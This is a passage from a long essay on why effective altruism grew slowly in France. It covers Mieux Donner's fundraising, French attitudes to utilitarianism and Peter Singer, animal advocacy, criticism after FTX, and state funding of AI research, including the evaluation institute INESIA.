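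The Swiss figure seems to contradict the claim that nobody had reached €1 million so early, but Effektiv Spenden was presumably already established in Germany before its first Swiss year. It could also build on the work of the Effective Altruism Foundation, which began in Basel and had been collecting money from German-speaking Swiss donors for years.

Mieux Donner hoped to repeat this success in the French-speaking part of the country, which has 22% of the Swiss population. If French speakers there had given at the national rate of Effektiv Spenden's first year, they would have contributed over €260,000, more than all of France did. They gave almost nothing, even though Effektiv Spenden had lent its donation platform, which let Swiss taxpayers claim relief on donations to every charity Mieux Donner recommended. French donors lacked this advantage. The materials were also in French, the region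 is rich, and paid effective altruism organisers were working in Geneva as early as 2019.

If tax had been the main obstacle in France, donations should have come more easily in French-speaking Switzerland, where the tax position was good. But Mieux Donner made little effort there. It did some outreach, took part in one event, and found "no natural traction". The result shows that a good tax position achieves little without people to promote it, not that French-speaking Swiss are unusually unwilling to give.

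### The second year

Mieux Donner raised far more in its second year. In March 2026, *Mieux Donner is hiring* (Barbe, 2026) reported that the organisation had raised over €1 million since its launch. At least €820,000 of that must have come in during the roughly eight months since the first anniversary, more than four times as much as in the whole first year. Mieux Donner now estimated that each euro it spent brought charities five or six euros they would not otherwise have received. It had the equivalent of two full-time staff and a budget of about €90,000.

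The organisation had also aimed to raise €1 million in 2025. The March total includes donations from the second half of 2024 and the beginning of 2026, so it probably missed that target, perhaps narrowly. Still, it passed €1 million in total soon after its second giving season, which puts it ahead of most organisations in its field. For comparison, Giving What We Can, which has been recruiting donors since 2009 and works in English, estimates a multiplier of seven on costs of $2.3 million in its *2025 Impact evaluation*.

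Fundraising at this scale can depend on a few people. Barbe wrote that one recruit might bring in donors who give €100,000 each, while a better one might bring in donors who give €500,000 each. In its first year, Mieux Donner was already advising several wealthy people who planned to give before the end of 2025. Some of the second-year growth may therefore come from a few large gifts that won't recur. A total of €1 million could come from a few such gifts or from many small ones.

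Mieux Donner received 424 applications in its 2026 recruitment round. It had planned to fill two jobs but hired three people, one of them part-time. About 70 people attended an online question session. Two of the four finalists came from a French job board for socially useful work, and none from an international directory of people who want high-impact careers. A year earlier, almost none of the candidates for communications director had known of effective altruism, yet the founders found that those who reached the end of the process shared their aims. French charity workers are evidently willing to take up these ideas when they are offered a salary and a clear explanation.

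Mieux Donner's seed grant came through a British incubator, as one would expect if French groups depended on foreign funders. The organisation has since secured operating money for further years, and it has raised several times what it costs to run. But its French donors give to malaria nets and climate policy, and hardly any of their money pays for its staff. French donations could therefore grow a great deal without the movement itself gaining a domestic funder.

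### Generosity, tax and knowledge

Three things could have kept donations to cost-effective charities low in France. The French might give little in general, the tax rules might favor gifts to other charities, or donors might not know that some charities achieve far more than others.

A general lack of generosity is the weakest of these explanations. Even after a good second year, Mieux Donner had raised in total about 0.02% of what French individuals give in one year. If the French gave half as much, there would still be ample money for a small organisation to attract. France générosités' *Baromètre de la générosité 2025* (2026), which follows 55 charities, found that individual giving rose by 3.6% in 2025, an increase of some €40 million on a base of about €1.2 billion.

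The French also give quickly when someone they like asks them to. ZEvent was a charity marathon at which French video-game streamers broadcast for several days while their viewers donated. Carenews' *Pour sa dernière édition, le ZEvent récolte près 33 millions d'euros* (2026) reports that the last edition, from 3 to 6 September 2026, raised almost €33 million for 22 charities. This was more than thirty times what Mieux Donner collected in its first twenty months. The viewers are mostly young, and they gave because streamers they watched every week asked them to and others in the chat were giving too, not because anyone had shown them a cost-effectiveness estimate.

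Tax has a real but limited effect on giving. It gives donors a good reason to prefer some recommended charities to others, and must have increased donations to the Against Malaria Foundation and reduced those to GiveDirectly. It also makes giving tedious, because donors who split a gift between several charities receive a separate receipt from each. Yet Mieux Donner's income multiplied in its second year under essentially the same rules, and its founders say they don't regard tax as a major barrier to growth. By the end of the first year, a few more of its recommended charities could offer tax relief, including the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat.

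How much tax relief matters to donors also depends on how much they think charities differ in effectiveness. Mieux Donner's *Associations qui reçoivent le plus de dons en France* (2026) cites an estimate that the most rigorously evaluated charities create 150 times as much wellbeing per euro as the average one, which far outweighs the threefold advantage of tax relief. Even if the true figure were ten, a donor who believed it would give up the relief and send money abroad. But donors who don't know about these differences, and think all honest charities do about equally well, would choose one that qualifies for the relief.

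This knowledge is almost certainly scarce. According to the same article, independent evaluators of effectiveness have recommended none of the 20 charities that receive the most donations in France, which include the Red Cross and the soup kitchens of the Restos du Cœur. Mieux Donner is hardly neutral, and evaluators such as GiveWell have never assessed most of these charities, so the lack of a recommendation doesn't show that they are ineffective. But the founders were surprised that none of the professionals they met at the big fairs for charities and foundations had heard of GiveWell, and that few were familiar with the idea of cost-effectiveness.

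Part of the French charity sector has considered measuring the effectiveness of donations and decided against it. Don en Confiance, which certifies charities that manage their money properly, praises organisations for telling donors what a year of gifts paid for. The successor to the disgraced ARC, for instance, could point to 300 research projects in 2020. Don en Confiance says the aim is not to measure how effective a gift was, because no donation can guarantee that researchers will find a cure. An effective altruist would answer that this uncertainty is why an estimate is needed, and would multiply the value of a cure by its probability. But after a scandal over stolen money, a charity first had to prove that donations were funding real research projects.

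Americans share this ignorance. Giving Multiplier's *We match donations to the charities of your choice*, an American fundraising page, cites a 2020 study by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, who asked Americans how much more the most effective charities achieve than average ones. The typical answer was about one and a half times, while experts said a hundred. Most Americans still don't know this, although they give far more than the French and have had GiveWell since 2007. So a lack of knowledge keeps effective giving small everywhere, and it can explain the French lag only if French donors had even fewer chances to learn. That was probably true until 2024, when Mieux Donner began publishing in French and trying to appear at the top of search results.

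Telling people is not enough either. With 14,000 visitors a month and 200 donors in a year, only a tiny fraction of the website's visitors can have given anything. The wording may matter. In the discussion of the launch, one reader passed on a Dutch economist's advice to tell donors that a charity does a hundred times as much good, rather than that it saves a life for $5,000. Mieux Donner tested several headlines for its home page. The winner invites readers to put impact at the heart of their giving and contains neither number.

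Effective altruism in other countries grew partly because existing members gave and talked about it, and France had few members to do this. Barbe expects Mieux Donner to raise money for several jobs in AI, which would bring its donors closer to what French members already support. The founders have also started to spend a small part of their time on foreign aid, and they suspect this work may turn out to matter most. France spent about €15 billion on aid in 2022, well over one and a half times what its people and companies gave to charity, though governments have cut the budget since. Spending 1% of that sum better would affect €150 million a year. If the French do expect the state to help the poor on their behalf, persuading officials to compare programmes by their results could achieve more than persuading donors.

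## Peter Singer and utilitarianism in France

Mieux Donner met little hostility to effective altruism, though its founders had some reason to expect more. French philosophers and social scientists have argued against utilitarianism since the nineteenth century, and one group has "anti-utilitarian" in its name. Yet hundreds of thousands of French people have voted for a party devoted to animals, a cause for which Peter Singer provided much of the modern philosophy.

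### Bentham, Kant and the rights of man

France was at first receptive to utilitarianism. Jeremy Bentham, the English jurist who systematized it, took a good deal from the French philosopher Helvétius, and in 1792 the revolutionary Assembly made Bentham an honorary citizen. Much of Europe first read him in French, in versions that Étienne Dumont of Geneva published from 1802. But Bentham despised the Revolution's best-known text, the Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen of 1789. It sets out natural and sacred rights that no government may take away, an idea he called "nonsense upon stilts". He thought that laws create rights, and that a law is good if it adds to people's happiness.

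If happiness is the only test, a majority might gain enough from mistreating one person to justify it. Utilitarians answer that people are happier where nobody has to fear being sacrificed, so rights are useful rules. Their critics want protection that doesn't depend on total happiness. French critics usually found it in Kant, who held that a person has dignity rather than a price, and that nobody may treat another merely as a means. Charles Renouvier adapted Kant's ethics for nineteenth-century republicans, and the state schools of the Third Republic taught a morality of duty that drew heavily on both men.

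French judges also rely on dignity. In 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, south of Paris, banned a nightclub show in which customers threw a man with dwarfism onto a mattress. The man, Manuel Wackenheim, wore protective clothing, earned his living this way and went to court to keep his job. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, upheld the ban in 1995, ruling that the show violated human dignity regardless of what Wackenheim thought. A utilitarian might also support a ban, but would first have to weigh his wages and the customers' fun against the risk of injury and the chance that such shows make life worse for other people of short stature, which the judges did not need to do.

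French officials are nevertheless used to such calculations. In 1844 Jules Dupuit, a state engineer, worked out how to measure the benefit of a bridge or canal from what its users would be willing to pay, and economists trace cost-benefit analysis back to his article. In 2013 a government commission under the economist Émile Quinet recommended valuing each death that a public project prevents at €3 million. Effective altruists make very similar calculations when they compare malaria charities. The French case against utilitarianism therefore comes mainly from philosophers and social scientists, and it has not stopped state engineers and economists from calculating this way.

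### How France forgot the utilitarians

Riba (2024) doubts that one can speak of a utilitarian morality in France. He describes how some French authors, among them Jean-Gustave Courcelle-Seneuil and Jean-Marie Guyau, borrowed particular utilitarian ideas at a time when philosophical systems were losing credibility. Guyau was about 19 when he wrote a long history and critique of utilitarianism in 1873, which he published in two parts in 1878 and 1879. He set out the theories before criticising them, and Saltel, in *Une critique naturaliste de l'utilitarisme*, credits him with knowing the texts well, including those of minor authors. Guyau argued that people who learn that their moral feelings are only useful habits will stop feeling bound by them.

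Later critics knew the texts less well. According to *The Reception of John Stuart Mill in France* (Guillin and Souafa, 2011), French philosophers and economists discussed Mill until at least the 1920s, but he then almost disappeared from French debate until the 1990s. A series of new editions followed, including *L'Utilitarisme* in 1998. Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), which many philosophers consider the most careful statement of utilitarianism, apparently had no complete French translation until Koci produced one for a doctoral thesis at Strasbourg, *De Mill à Kant* (2020). By then, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, the most influential modern alternative to utilitarianism, had been available in French for 33 years.

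For much of the twentieth century, the main French guide to utilitarianism was Élie Halévy's *La formation du radicalisme philosophique* (1901–1904), a history of Bentham and his followers. In Halévy's account, the Benthamites assumed that people pursue their own interests and asked how society could make those interests agree. They thought that interests agree naturally in a market, where a baker earns a living by feeding others, but that elsewhere the legislator has to align them with penalties. If a thief expects to gain €100 and has a one in four chance of being caught, the fine must exceed €400 for the theft to lose him money on average.

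Mongin (2018), in *Le radicalisme philosophique*, points out that Halévy follows Bentham's career in great detail but gives less room to John Stuart Mill than to his father James. Halévy's readers therefore learned less about John Stuart Mill, the utilitarian who worked hardest to separate the doctrine from selfishness. He wanted people to weigh their own happiness against other people's as impartially as a benevolent spectator would.

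Vergara (1998), in *A Critique of Elie Halévy*, argues that Halévy's account seriously distorts British moral philosophy, though most readers consider the account excellent. Readers of Halévy risk confusing a claim about psychology, that people seek their own pleasure, with a claim about morality, that the right act is the one that makes everyone as happy as possible. Bentham often seems to hold both. Singer holds only the moral claim, and his argument about the drowning child would make no sense if people could care only about themselves. Yet French surveys of ethics still put utilitarianism among the moralities of self-interest, as the title of Jolibert (2017), *Les morales de l’intérêt*, does.

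### The anti-utilitarian movement

In 1981 the sociologist Alain Caillé founded the Mouvement anti-utilitariste dans les sciences sociales. Its acronym, MAUSS, is a tribute to the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, whose *Essai sur le don* (1925) describes societies in which people are obliged to give, accept gifts and give something back. Caillé's movement wants to build a general social science on this cycle. It holds that a gift creates a bond between people, and is neither a sacrifice nor a disguised purchase. It argues that economists overlook this bond when they explain everything by individual calculation.

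Caillé has acknowledged that the movement's target is unclear. In his introduction to Revue du MAUSS's *De l'anti-utilitarisme* (2006), he admitted that it had called itself anti-utilitarian partly by chance, believing that it was following Mauss and his uncle Émile Durkheim. Neither had meant anything very precise by the word, and Durkheim was mainly attacking Herbert Spencer, whose sociology was only loosely linked to Bentham. Caillé himself traced utilitarianism back to Socrates and defined it as any view of life in which people always act for the sake of something else, and ultimately for their own benefit.

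Only half of that definition fits an effective altruist. Someone who gives a tenth of their income for bed nets in Malawi is not the one who benefits, but they do treat the gift as a means and would switch to another charity if its estimates looked better. Many ordinary donors would share Caillé's discomfort with this. Mauss had also written that charity still wounds the person who accepts it, because they can't give anything back, and a mother in Malawi can return nothing to a donor in Lyon. An effective altruist would reply that the net still protects her child, and that donors who put their own sense of connection first leave other people worse off.

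Much of the movement's evidence concerns selfish calculation, which Singer also rejects. In the 2006 issue, Nicolas Eber describes an experiment in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Purely selfish players would offer almost nothing and accept almost any offer, but average offers in about 15 societies ranged from 26% to 57% of the sum. These results count against economists' assumption that everyone is selfish, but utilitarianism does not require that assumption.

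Christian Laval raises a more serious difficulty in his essay on Bentham in the same issue. He asks why, if only effects count, torture or even infanticide should be forbidden when the community needs it. By 2008 the movement was also publishing kinder readings. Revue du MAUSS's *L’homme est-il un animal sympathique ?* (2008) included an essay by Marie-Laure Leroy that presents Bentham's doctrine as sympathy for the greatest number, and a text by Guyau on the love of humanity in utilitarian morals.

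### Audard, Ogien and the question of rights

Catherine Audard, a French philosopher at the London School of Economics, has done much to make the utilitarians available in French. She co-translated the 1998 edition of Mill and edited a three-volume anthology published in 1999. She argues that the French have mistaken utilitarianism, an ethic of impartial concern, for a defence of egoism. She also translated Rawls, a critic of utilitarianism, so her defence of it is not partisan.

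Ruwen Ogien, who worked at the national research centre CNRS until his death in 2017, went further. In *Les concepts de l'éthique* (2008), he and Christine Tappolet argued that the usual objections to judging acts by their consequences are weaker than they look. Ogien's own "minimal ethics" draws on Mill's principle that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others, and doesn't require anyone to maximise happiness. He distrusted appeals to dignity because they let the state forbid things that consenting adults do without hurting anyone, as happened when Wackenheim lost his job.

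These replies deal well with the charge of selfishness, but less well with Laval's question. A utilitarian can say torture nearly always does more harm than good, or accept that it would be right in some extreme case. Neither reply will satisfy someone who thinks people have rights whatever the consequences. Specialists still debate how to combine the greatest happiness with liberty and human rights, as de Champs (2015) explains in *Utilitarisme et liberté*. Most effective altruists avoid the problem by saying their movement doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Buying bed nets violates nobody's rights, and Kant himself thought there was a duty to help others.

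### Singer's French readers

Singer's two main works of moral philosophy each appeared in French 18 years after the original. *Animal Liberation* (1975) came out as *La Libération animale* in 1993, and *Practical Ethics* (1979) as *Questions d'éthique pratique* in 1997. His book on poverty, *Sauver une vie*, came out in the same year as the English edition.

Some of Singer's critics wrote before the translations appeared. Luc Ferry, later minister of education, attacked the animal liberation movement in *Le Nouvel Ordre écologique* (1992), a widely read book that defends a humanism drawn from Rousseau and Kant. Ferry argues that human beings are special because they can break free of nature, and that Singer's ethics ignores this difference. Élisabeth de Fontenay, whose *Le Silence des bêtes* (1998) traces how philosophers have treated animals since antiquity, has spent much of her career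 defending animals but found Singer's way of doing so intolerable.

Fontenay thinks it degrading to compare disabled people with animals at all, as Singer does in a central step of his argument. Singer holds that equal suffering matters equally, whether in a pig or a human. He calls ignoring the pig's suffering because of its species "speciesism", a prejudice like racism. He argues that greater human intelligence cannot justify the difference in treatment, because a few humans with severe mental disabilities are less intelligent than an adult pig, and nobody thinks we may eat them. He concludes that species alone cannot justify it either.

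In *Practical Ethics*, Singer argues that killing is especially wrong when the victim has hopes for the future, which a newborn does not, and that parents of a severely disabled baby should in some cases be able to choose its death. Critics who object to this have usually understood him correctly. In Germany in 1989, protesters in Saarbrücken shouted him down over these views, and other organisers cancelled his lectures. Nothing comparable happened in France, yet its effective altruism movement is smaller than Germany's.

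On 23 May 2024, Singer spoke in Paris at the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers (Cnam), a public institution best known for adult education. Cnam's *What ethics, actions and measurements to do the most good?* lists AEF as a partner. Singer spoke in English with automatic French subtitles. The four panellists, none of them a moral philosopher, were a health economist, a cognitive scientist from CNRS, a journalist who specialises in philanthropy, and a representative of Ambitious Impact, the charity that trained Mieux Donner's founders. The event was about doing the most good, but most of Singer's French readers know him as the author of *La Libération animale*, and he signed copies of its new edition afterwards over vegan food.

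### From Lyon to L214

A small group of activists in Lyon, including David Olivier and Yves Bonnardel, founded *Les Cahiers antispécistes* in 1991. They were translating and discussing Singer two years before *Animal Liberation* appeared in French as *La Libération animale*, a translation Olivier revised. The magazine, which never promoted a single doctrine, gave French activists a vocabulary and nearly two decades of argument in their own language. In February 2008 it published a call by Antoine Comiti and Estiva Reus to abolish meat. That year Comiti, Brigitte Gothière and Sébastien Arsac, who had been campaigning against foie gras, founded the association L214.

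L214 became famous for undercover films. In October 2015 it published footage from the slaughterhouse in Alès, and the town temporarily closed it. More films followed, and in 2016 the National Assembly set up an inquiry into slaughterhouses. In 2018 Parliament banned new buildings for caged hens. In the 2019 European elections the Parti animaliste, a separate organisation, won about 490,000 votes, or 2.2%, with hardly any campaign. Voting takes less effort than joining a movement, but no other idea of Singer's has attracted nearly as much support in France.

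L214's work attracted effective altruist funders. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it about €1.1 million for its work on chickens raised for meat, over six times what Mieux Donner would raise in its first year. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities roughly as GiveWell recommends global poverty charities, also listed L214 for several years as one of its second-tier charities. Members of the French movement have since started smaller projects. EA Forum's *France*, a list of posts about the country, includes Corentin Biteau's announcement of a national observatory on insect farming, an industry that could raise very large numbers of animals.

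The sociologist Jocelyne Porcher, a former farmer and a regular contributor to the *Revue du MAUSS*, sees traditional farming as an exchange of gifts in which farmers owe their animals a good life. In *Cause animale, cause du capital* (2019), she accused animal rights groups of clearing the way for investors in laboratory-grown meat. She and other critics of L214 cited its American grant as evidence. L214 answered that the money paid for a campaign against the worst practices in chicken farming. The anti-utilitarian tradition thus contributed to opposition to L214, but the association continued to grow.

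Several things helped Singer's ideas about animals spread in France when his ideas about poverty did not. Film of a badly stunned calf shocks people who have never heard of utilitarianism. L214 could also appeal to a principle already in French law. It is named after an article of the rural code, based on a law of 1976, that recognises animals as sentient beings. People who rejected Singer's philosophy could still take part. In 2013 Ferry and Fontenay signed a manifesto calling for a better status for animals in the civil code, and Parliament changed the code in 2015. People who dislike effective altruism's reasoning have fewer ways to take part, because the movement offers mostly that reasoning.

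The activists in Lyon had also started early and written for French readers, whereas effective altruism arrived with foreign organisations, an English vocabulary and priorities that others had already chosen.

### Estiva Reus's study

In 2019 Reus devoted a whole issue of *Les Cahiers antispécistes*, well over 200 pages, to effective altruism. Reus had earlier translated an essay by Mill, in an edition that Vergara introduced, and knew the philosophy better than most French critics. *L'Industrie du bien* (Reus 2019) begins with American philanthropy, then covers the movement and its ideas, and ends with its work for animals. Reus advises readers not to rely only on what the movement publishes about itself, just as they wouldn't judge a product only by its manufacturer's claims.

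Reus doesn't take sides on effective altruism. She sees the movement as varied, and thinks French activists have no chance of steering it and little chance of finding a job in it, so they should take what is useful and leave the rest. But she considers it thoroughly utilitarian, which most of its leaders would dispute, and devotes a chapter to the "mirages" of quantification. She also thinks its organisations, money and ideas remain mainly Anglo-American. She noticed that people on French-language animal forums who felt close to effective altruism called themselves consequentialists and talked about cost-benefit analysis, but seldom discussed who paid for what.

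Reus's chapter on philanthropy weakens one of the usual explanations for France, that a large state drives out private charity. The Charities Aid Foundation's 2016 comparison found no significant correlation between how much households give and how much the state spends or how heavily it taxes income. The one exception was that giving was lower where employers paid higher rates of social security contributions, but the foundation suspected that this was an error or the effect of something else. Reus warns that the underlying figures are fragile.

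The debate among French animal activists has continued in the same spirit. L'Amorce, an antispeciesist review, published a French version of the philosopher Richard Chappell's response to *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a 2023 collection of essays against effective altruism. Chappell finds one good point in the book but complains that it offers very little evidence and will convince only readers who already trust the activists who wrote it.

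### After FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised most of his fortune to effective altruist causes. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The scandal gave many French journalists their first reason to write about the movement, and their articles and books combine largely unrelated objections.

French criticism of billionaires' philanthropy is older than the FTX scandal. In 2017, La Vie des idées published an interview with the sociologist Linsey McGoey, whose book on the Gates Foundation examines its policies around the world. Critics of this kind object that a few rich people, unelected and helped by tax relief, decide which diseases or schools deserve attention. This objection applies whether or not the donors are utilitarians. It has particular force in France, where many people expect elected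 governments to make such choices. Effective altruists reply that whether society should allow billionaires is a separate question from what existing billionaires should do with their money. After FTX's bankruptcy, MacAskill condemned the fraud and said that no good cause could have excused it, but he and others had accepted Bankman-Fried's money and praised his generosity.

Other critics focus mainly on Silicon Valley. In *Les prophètes de l'IA* (2024), the journalist Thibault Prévost argues that the AI industry uses talk of machines that could destroy humanity as marketing, because it makes the industry's products seem immensely powerful and distracts from the harm they already do. Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet, in *Apocalypse Nerds* (2025), describe how part of the technology elite turned to authoritarian politics. Both books place longtermism and rationalism among the ideologies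 of the Californian rich. Both movements do have personal and financial ties to this group, but the marketing argument does not easily explain why many people who fear AI want governments to restrict it or pause its development, or why technology companies have often lobbied against such rules.

Longtermism is also where the old objections to utilitarian ethics return. In a well-known calculation, Bostrom assumed that the future could contain at least 10¹⁶ human lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth

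10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million, which is far more than any malaria charity can hope to save. A critic who starts from rights will ask whether such a number could justify sacrificing people who are alive now. MacAskill answers that longtermists should respect rights, and that preventing pandemics or AI disasters is worthwhile for the present generation alone. That is a good defence of most current projects, though it makes the huge number unnecessary.

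Some French opposition comes from disagreement about what AI can do, not from ethics. In 2023, Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who then led AI research at Meta, called the idea of machines taking over the world "preposterously ridiculous".

French coverage had become more curious by 2026. Broi (2026), in *Effective Altruism*, calls the movement an extremely varied group of people and organisations that can now direct money and influence research in some fields. The foresight journal *Futuribles*, which published the article in June, still considered the movement little known, though with a growing audience in technology. In November the online magazine *Le Grand Continent* published a long interview with Broi, *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?*. In the introduction, Puel (2026) writes that Bankman-Fried had used the movement to hide his fraud behind a veil of virtue, but invites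 readers to look beyond this.

The stock market debut of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, prompted the interview. Puel cites an estimate that the debut could direct up to $156 billion to philanthropy, and sees the movement's influence behind the figure. The first question is how a method for judging anti-poverty programmes ended up serving the giants of AI. The debut has given French readers a much more prominent reason to form an opinion of effective altruism than AEF could have.

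### Whom could hostility have kept out?

Mieux Donner's founders think it met so little pushback because most people in France don't know effective altruism, and the few who do came across it five to ten years ago and are now glad to give. If the movement's name had been harmful, donations should have fallen, but they rose, though for many other reasons. This evidence is limited because people who dislike effective altruism are unlikely to contact a charity that recommends it, so the founders would seldom hear from them.

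Effective altruism is little known in other countries too. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that about 1% to 7% of American adults had heard of it, depending on how strictly one checks their answers. The French public's unfamiliarity with it therefore doesn't explain why France is behind other countries.

Hostility could still reduce membership in a country where hardly anyone has heard of the movement, because members come only from the few who have. Suppose one graduate in 50 comes across effective altruism, and one in 20 of those would normally join. If hostility put off half these potential members, the movement would be half the size, yet a fundraiser talking to graduates at random would almost never notice. Mieux Donner's experience is good evidence that the label doesn't stop the public from donating, but much weaker evidence about recruitment.

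Recent press criticism is an unlikely cause, because France was already well behind Germany in 2020, two years before FTX collapsed. Journalists seem to have been indifferent more often than hostile. Some asked Mieux Donner for information and then never replied to its founders' detailed answers.

Most French pupils take a compulsory philosophy course in their last year of school, and Mill is on the list of authors, so a graduate can recognise utilitarian reasoning without having heard of effective altruism. If their teacher presented utilitarianism as a theory of self-interest, or as a doctrine that permits sacrificing one person to save five, they may have rejected it before encountering the movement. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Any such effect would also have to outweigh the appeal of utilitarian calculations to engineers and economists, who are well represented among the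 movement's French members.

Hostility to utilitarianism probably kept out academic philosophers more than any other group. Ord and MacAskill could develop their ideas at Oxford because senior philosophers there took utilitarianism seriously and supervised their work. A French student with the same interests in 2005 would have found few professors who specialised in Mill, let alone Singer. Without such professors, France produced no group of young philosophers with the standing to start a movement. But a movement can also start outside universities. The activists who brought Singer's ideas about animals to France did so through a small magazine and their own translations.

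## State funding of research and the national AI safety institute

French academics have a large say in who joins them. A student who wants to work on AI safety must convince committees whose members work on other subjects, as philosophers who admired Mill once had to convince Kantians. Most money for academic research comes from the state, so a new subject may need the support of civil servants as well as professors.

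### Permanent posts

Young French researchers often hope for a permanent post at a university or national research body. The main research bodies for AI are CNRS, which covers all disciplines, and Inria, which specialises in computer science.

CNRS has a national committee with about forty sections, each responsible for a group of disciplines. Researchers elect two thirds of each section's 21 members. The section ranks the candidates in its field, and a second jury settles the final list. CNRS hires roughly 250 junior researchers a year, so each section has only a few posts to fill. Candidates need a doctorate and publications that the section respects. Much of the early work on AI safety appeared as posts on LessWrong, and these would have counted for little in an application.

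Candidates for university posts usually need a national council to certify them as qualified in their discipline. Each university decides which department gets a vacant post and what the new lecturer should work on, and a committee with many outside members chooses the lecturer. A department that advertised a post in AI safety would have to give up a hire in an older specialty.

Inria is probably the most open of the three to new subjects. Its researchers work in teams of perhaps twenty people with a common programme, and because a team lasts at most 12 years, the institute regularly has to replace old subjects with new ones. But an established researcher has to propose each team, and outside experts review the plan before Inria's management approves it.

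Researchers with permanent posts have a great deal of freedom. Nobody can order a CNRS mathematician to stop thinking about AI safety, and their salary does not depend on a funder's priorities. These posts are hard to get, but one way is to work on a recognised subject that also bears on safety. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, who wrote *Le fabuleux chantier* with Lê Nguyên Hoang, did his doctorate on how machine learning can cope with participants who send false data. Any specialist in distributed computing could see the value of that work, and the École polytechnique later hired him.

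### Project grants and government programmes

A permanent post covers the researcher's salary but not doctoral students or large amounts of computing. Researchers usually seek funding for those from the national research agency (ANR), which the government set up in 2005. Applicants to its main yearly call send a short proposal in the autumn and, if a committee of academics approves it, a full one in the spring, with results in the summer. About a quarter of proposals have succeeded in recent years, compared with little more than a tenth in the mid-2010s. A research organisation has to host the project, so someone without an academic base can't apply alone.

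The government chooses the themes of the largest programmes. Much of the money comes from France 2030, an investment plan that Inria's *French Program Agency for Digital Science and Technology* (2025) puts at €54 billion over five years. The prime minister's investment secretariat oversees the plan, and ANR is its main operator for research and higher education, according to ANR's *Des Programmes d’investissements d’avenir (PIA) à France 2030* (2026).

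The national AI research programme officially started on 25 March 2024, with €73 million over six years, according to CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024). According to LRI's *PEPR IA*, the government had set the objectives in a mission letter sent on 14 December 2022 to CNRS, Inria and CEA, the atomic energy commission, which also does a lot of computing research. The letter gave the three organisations two months to design the programme. Anyone who wanted to add a subject therefore had to persuade the officials before the letter or a senior scientist in the weeks after it.

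Existing institutions can have an advantage in winning state funding. In June 2023, ANR invited bids for centres of AI research and training in two rounds. According to ANR's *IA Cluster*, the first round was only for the four existing interdisciplinary AI institutes, which could skip the letter-of-intent preselection that other candidates had to pass. An international committee judged the full bids in both rounds.

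The state still funded research on AI safety in a broad sense. One project in the €73 million programme, SAIF, uses formal methods to examine neural networks. These methods prove mathematically that a program can't do certain things, and French computer scientists had already used them to check flight-control software for Airbus. From 2021, the state and large companies also paid for Confiance.ai, a €45 million programme to make AI reliable enough for aircraft, cars and power stations. Most of this work is on systems whose correct behaviour engineers can specify in advance. In Britain and the United States, researchers funded by private donors worried more about general systems that might pursue goals nobody had specified.

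By its own count, France 2030 has put €3.3 billion into AI through nearly 700 projects, an average of about €4.7 million each, and more than €420 million of its money has gone to training and research in AI. France has plenty of public money for AI, but little of it comes in amounts small enough for one graduate who wants to spend six months trying out an idea.

### Private grants and the non-profit share of research

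An applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund needs neither a doctorate nor a host institution. A few people who know the field read a short application, often reply within weeks, and may grant a few tens of thousands of dollars. They can accept a high rate of failure because each failed grant loses little money. Private grantees have to apply again when the money runs out, whereas a CNRS researcher has a salary until retirement. A small group of grantmakers can also be as narrow in its tastes as a CNRS section, and someone who disagrees with them has few other funders to approach.

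The table uses Eurostat's figures on who paid for research and development around 2018, the last years when its statistics included Britain. Most of the funding not shown came from abroad.

| Country | Government | Business | Private non-profit bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | about 32% | about 56% | under 2% |
| Germany | about 28% | about 66% | under 0.5% |
| Britain | about 26% | about 55% | about 5% |

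The share of research funded by non-profit bodies was at least two and a half times as large in Britain as in France. Britain's statistical office has since raised its estimate of total research spending by about half, so the same charitable money would now make up closer to 3% of the total, still well above the French share.

These figures are weak evidence about AI safety in particular. Most British charitable research money goes to medicine, through bodies such as the Wellcome Trust and Cancer Research UK. Grants from American foundations, which paid for much of the AI safety work in Britain, count as money from abroad. The table does show that British scientists are more used to raising money from private foundations, and that Germany relies on them even less than France does.

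### INESIA

France was slower than Britain to create a public body for AI safety, though it had early advice to do so from Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank with many large companies among its members. In April 2023, the think tank's *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* argued that Europe could hardly catch up with the United States and China in AI generally, and should specialise in safe and trustworthy systems. Its later note, *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, pointed out that Britain, the United States and Singapore had announced safety institutes in late 2023 and that France was behind. The note called for an evaluation centre in 2024 as a first step towards a full authority.

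The government launched the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, days before an international AI summit in Paris. It brings together four existing public bodies: Inria; ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; LNE, which tests products and measuring instruments; and PEReN, a team of data scientists who help the state regulate digital platforms. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* describes more than a year of joint work before the launch.

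INESIA's remit is to study the effects of AI scientifically, especially on security, and to represent France in the international network of AI safety institutes. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) links this to the government's wish to use AI in sensitive fields such as medicine and education. The general secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's directorate for business steer the institute. The secretariat has reason to look for dangers, while the directorate wants French companies to adopt AI quickly.

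INESIA was built from existing bodies, so it had experienced people from the first day. LNE had been testing AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language processing systems, image processing systems and robots (LNE 2025). But INESIA has no legal personality, so it can't employ anyone. Its staff are employed by its four members and have other work to do.

The government earmarked €36 million from France 2030 for the institute, INESIA. By 30 June 2025 it had committed none of the money and had not chosen an agency to manage it, according to the national audit office's report *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Cour des comptes, 2025). The other six schemes in the same part of the AI strategy had committed their whole budgets. INESIA was the newest of the seven, so some delay was normal, but the auditors urged the government to turn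 it into something concrete.

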